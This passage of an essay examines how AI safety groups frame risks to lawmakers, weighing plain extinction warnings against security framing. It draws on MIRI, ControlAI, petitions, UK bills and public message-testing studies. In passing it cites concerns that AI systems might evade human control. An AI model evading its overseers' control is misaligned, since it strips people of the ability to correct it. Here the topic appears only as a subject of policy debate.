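The June 2026 executive order fits these warnings, since it covers hacking but not loss of control. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a count of members of Congress from that January, fits them too. It found roughly 20 who took artificial general intelligence seriously, but two of the Republicans, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing the race to China. The total is rough because AI models scored the members' statements. The two Republicans' views still show that a politician can accept that powerful AI is coming and conclude that America should hurry.

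Defenders of security framing can point to Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official who testified about superintelligence to the House committee on China. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Rep. Jill Tokuda then asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its AI systems. Rep. Dusty Johnson suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many members.

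So a security setting can be a good place to discuss loss of control, at least when the witness names the danger. But at an informal meeting in spring 2026, a lawmaker was blunter than the advocate. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*.

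But plain language didn't win stronger measures in 2025 either. CAIP described loss of control on the first page of its comment and asked for audits, but the AI Action Plan required none. Cautious wording therefore can't be the main reason federal policy was weak that year. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties became more worried about developers losing control of their models only after the cyber incidents of 2026.

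### The cost to trust

Soares also thinks that people notice when advocates hold something back. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much greater worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps within three years.

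Soares's main example is California's SB 1047, whose drafters he had advised to be more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because nobody who expected everyone to die would respond with a bill about annual reports, and people found the mismatch "fishy". He concedes that the evidence fits both readings. He also understates the bill, which required far more than reports.

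The head of CeSIA, an advocacy group, writes that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely in private obscure it in public. About ten civil society organizations once sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. But it had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now regrets. This account is based on one person's experience, mostly in Europe and at international forums, and CeSIA's head tells readers to discount the argument because it comes from someone who runs an advocacy group.

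One reply is that choosing a subject to suit an audience isn't lying. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are real dangers, and ARI could argue in good faith for testing against them. Even CeSIA's head thinks it sometimes makes sense not to be fully blunt in a first meeting.

Even the groups that speak most plainly adapt their messages. MIRI told the White House that its recommendations would be useful regardless of what officials thought about extinction. According to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI first asked British lawmakers to support binding regulation, then moved on to a ban as they learned more. ControlAI had also once campaigned against deepfakes. In the comments on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay by ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour, one reader suspected that the campaign's real purpose had been to slow AI down.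 Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

There is no clear example of a lawmaker who dropped a safety group after discovering that it was more worried than it had let on. The nearest case is the attack on Humans First over its ties to CAIS. Unclear funding and origins did more damage there than softened warnings, but the case shows how opponents can use a gap between a group's public image and the motives of the people who created it.

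### What plain warnings achieved

MIRI tested its own advice with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2025. Before publication, they asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, also endorsed it. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately wouldn't do so in public.

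Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of a Harvard talk about the book. They asked people before and after the talk how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two responses could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. It rose by 12 points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

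The audience arrived already more alarmed than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. The speaker also co-authored the study, which had no control group and took its second measurement right after the event. It supports the modest claim that a blunt talk can shift the views of interested newcomers, at least in the short term.

In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A campaigner's handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, reports more than 136,000 signatures. Eleven months later, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The idea had reached Congress, though the bill had little chance of passing. Sanders drew on AI companies' own admissions about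 control as much as on any petition.

ControlAI has the most measurable results. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza, 125 British parliamentarians had backed its statement by May 5, 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisers did most of this work in sixteen months. Among the politicians ControlAI met who weren't already supporters, nearly half signed. The paper, written by members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI, compares its campaign with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. A campaign for a climate and nature bill, for example, took about five and a half years to win 246 supporters.

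How much a signature means is less certain. A commenter on Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories at the time. The commenter looked up five signatories and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Another 33 members had recently signed a motion about chatbots, so collecting names against AI may not be very hard. Alfour replied that experts had wrongly told ControlAI that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction at all. The signatures do support that narrower claim.

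ControlAI's supporters have also taken some action in Parliament. In March 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed letting ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

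The wording of these efforts makes it harder to treat plain warnings and security framing as alternatives. In its statement, ControlAI mentions extinction and also says superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". Sobel's proposal is called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. When the House of Lords debated control of advanced AI in January 2026, the question cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control (House of Lords Library), so security agencies can evidently discuss loss of control too.

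Plain warnings may also do harm. After someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reporters linked the suspect to messages in an online group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of warnings coming from a small, technical community. However, one suspect's behavior is very little evidence of how most people respond to such warnings.

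### Which messages move people

Research on the general public mostly supports emphasizing concrete harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

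This method ranks messages against one another, so even a persuasive message can finish last if the others are better. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the whole score for mental health. People who choose a message in an online survey also may not act on it politically. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment risks to politics.

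A British trial came closer to measuring action. The Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which reports the results secondhand, gives scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs and 14 for extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The two studies' results differ on jobs, but extinction came last in both.

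According to the same post, which cites Seismic, public concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe that concern as steady at around 60 percent. The evidence that plain warnings have backfired is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they fail to mobilize people.

Concrete messages have a drawback that these studies couldn't measure, which follows from Soares's point about remedies. People who join a data center protest, like the ones Humans First organized, will expect a law about data centers, which might not make any AI model safer.

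The result about weapons may be the most relevant to the groups' choices in 2025, because IAPS and ARI were writing to a Republican administration and messages about weapons did best among Republican voters. But officials may respond differently from voters, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have done relatively few studies of political elites. Many British legislators signed a statement about extinction after ControlAI briefed them, but that doesn't show whether a briefing about cyberattacks would have won more signatures or led to stronger laws.
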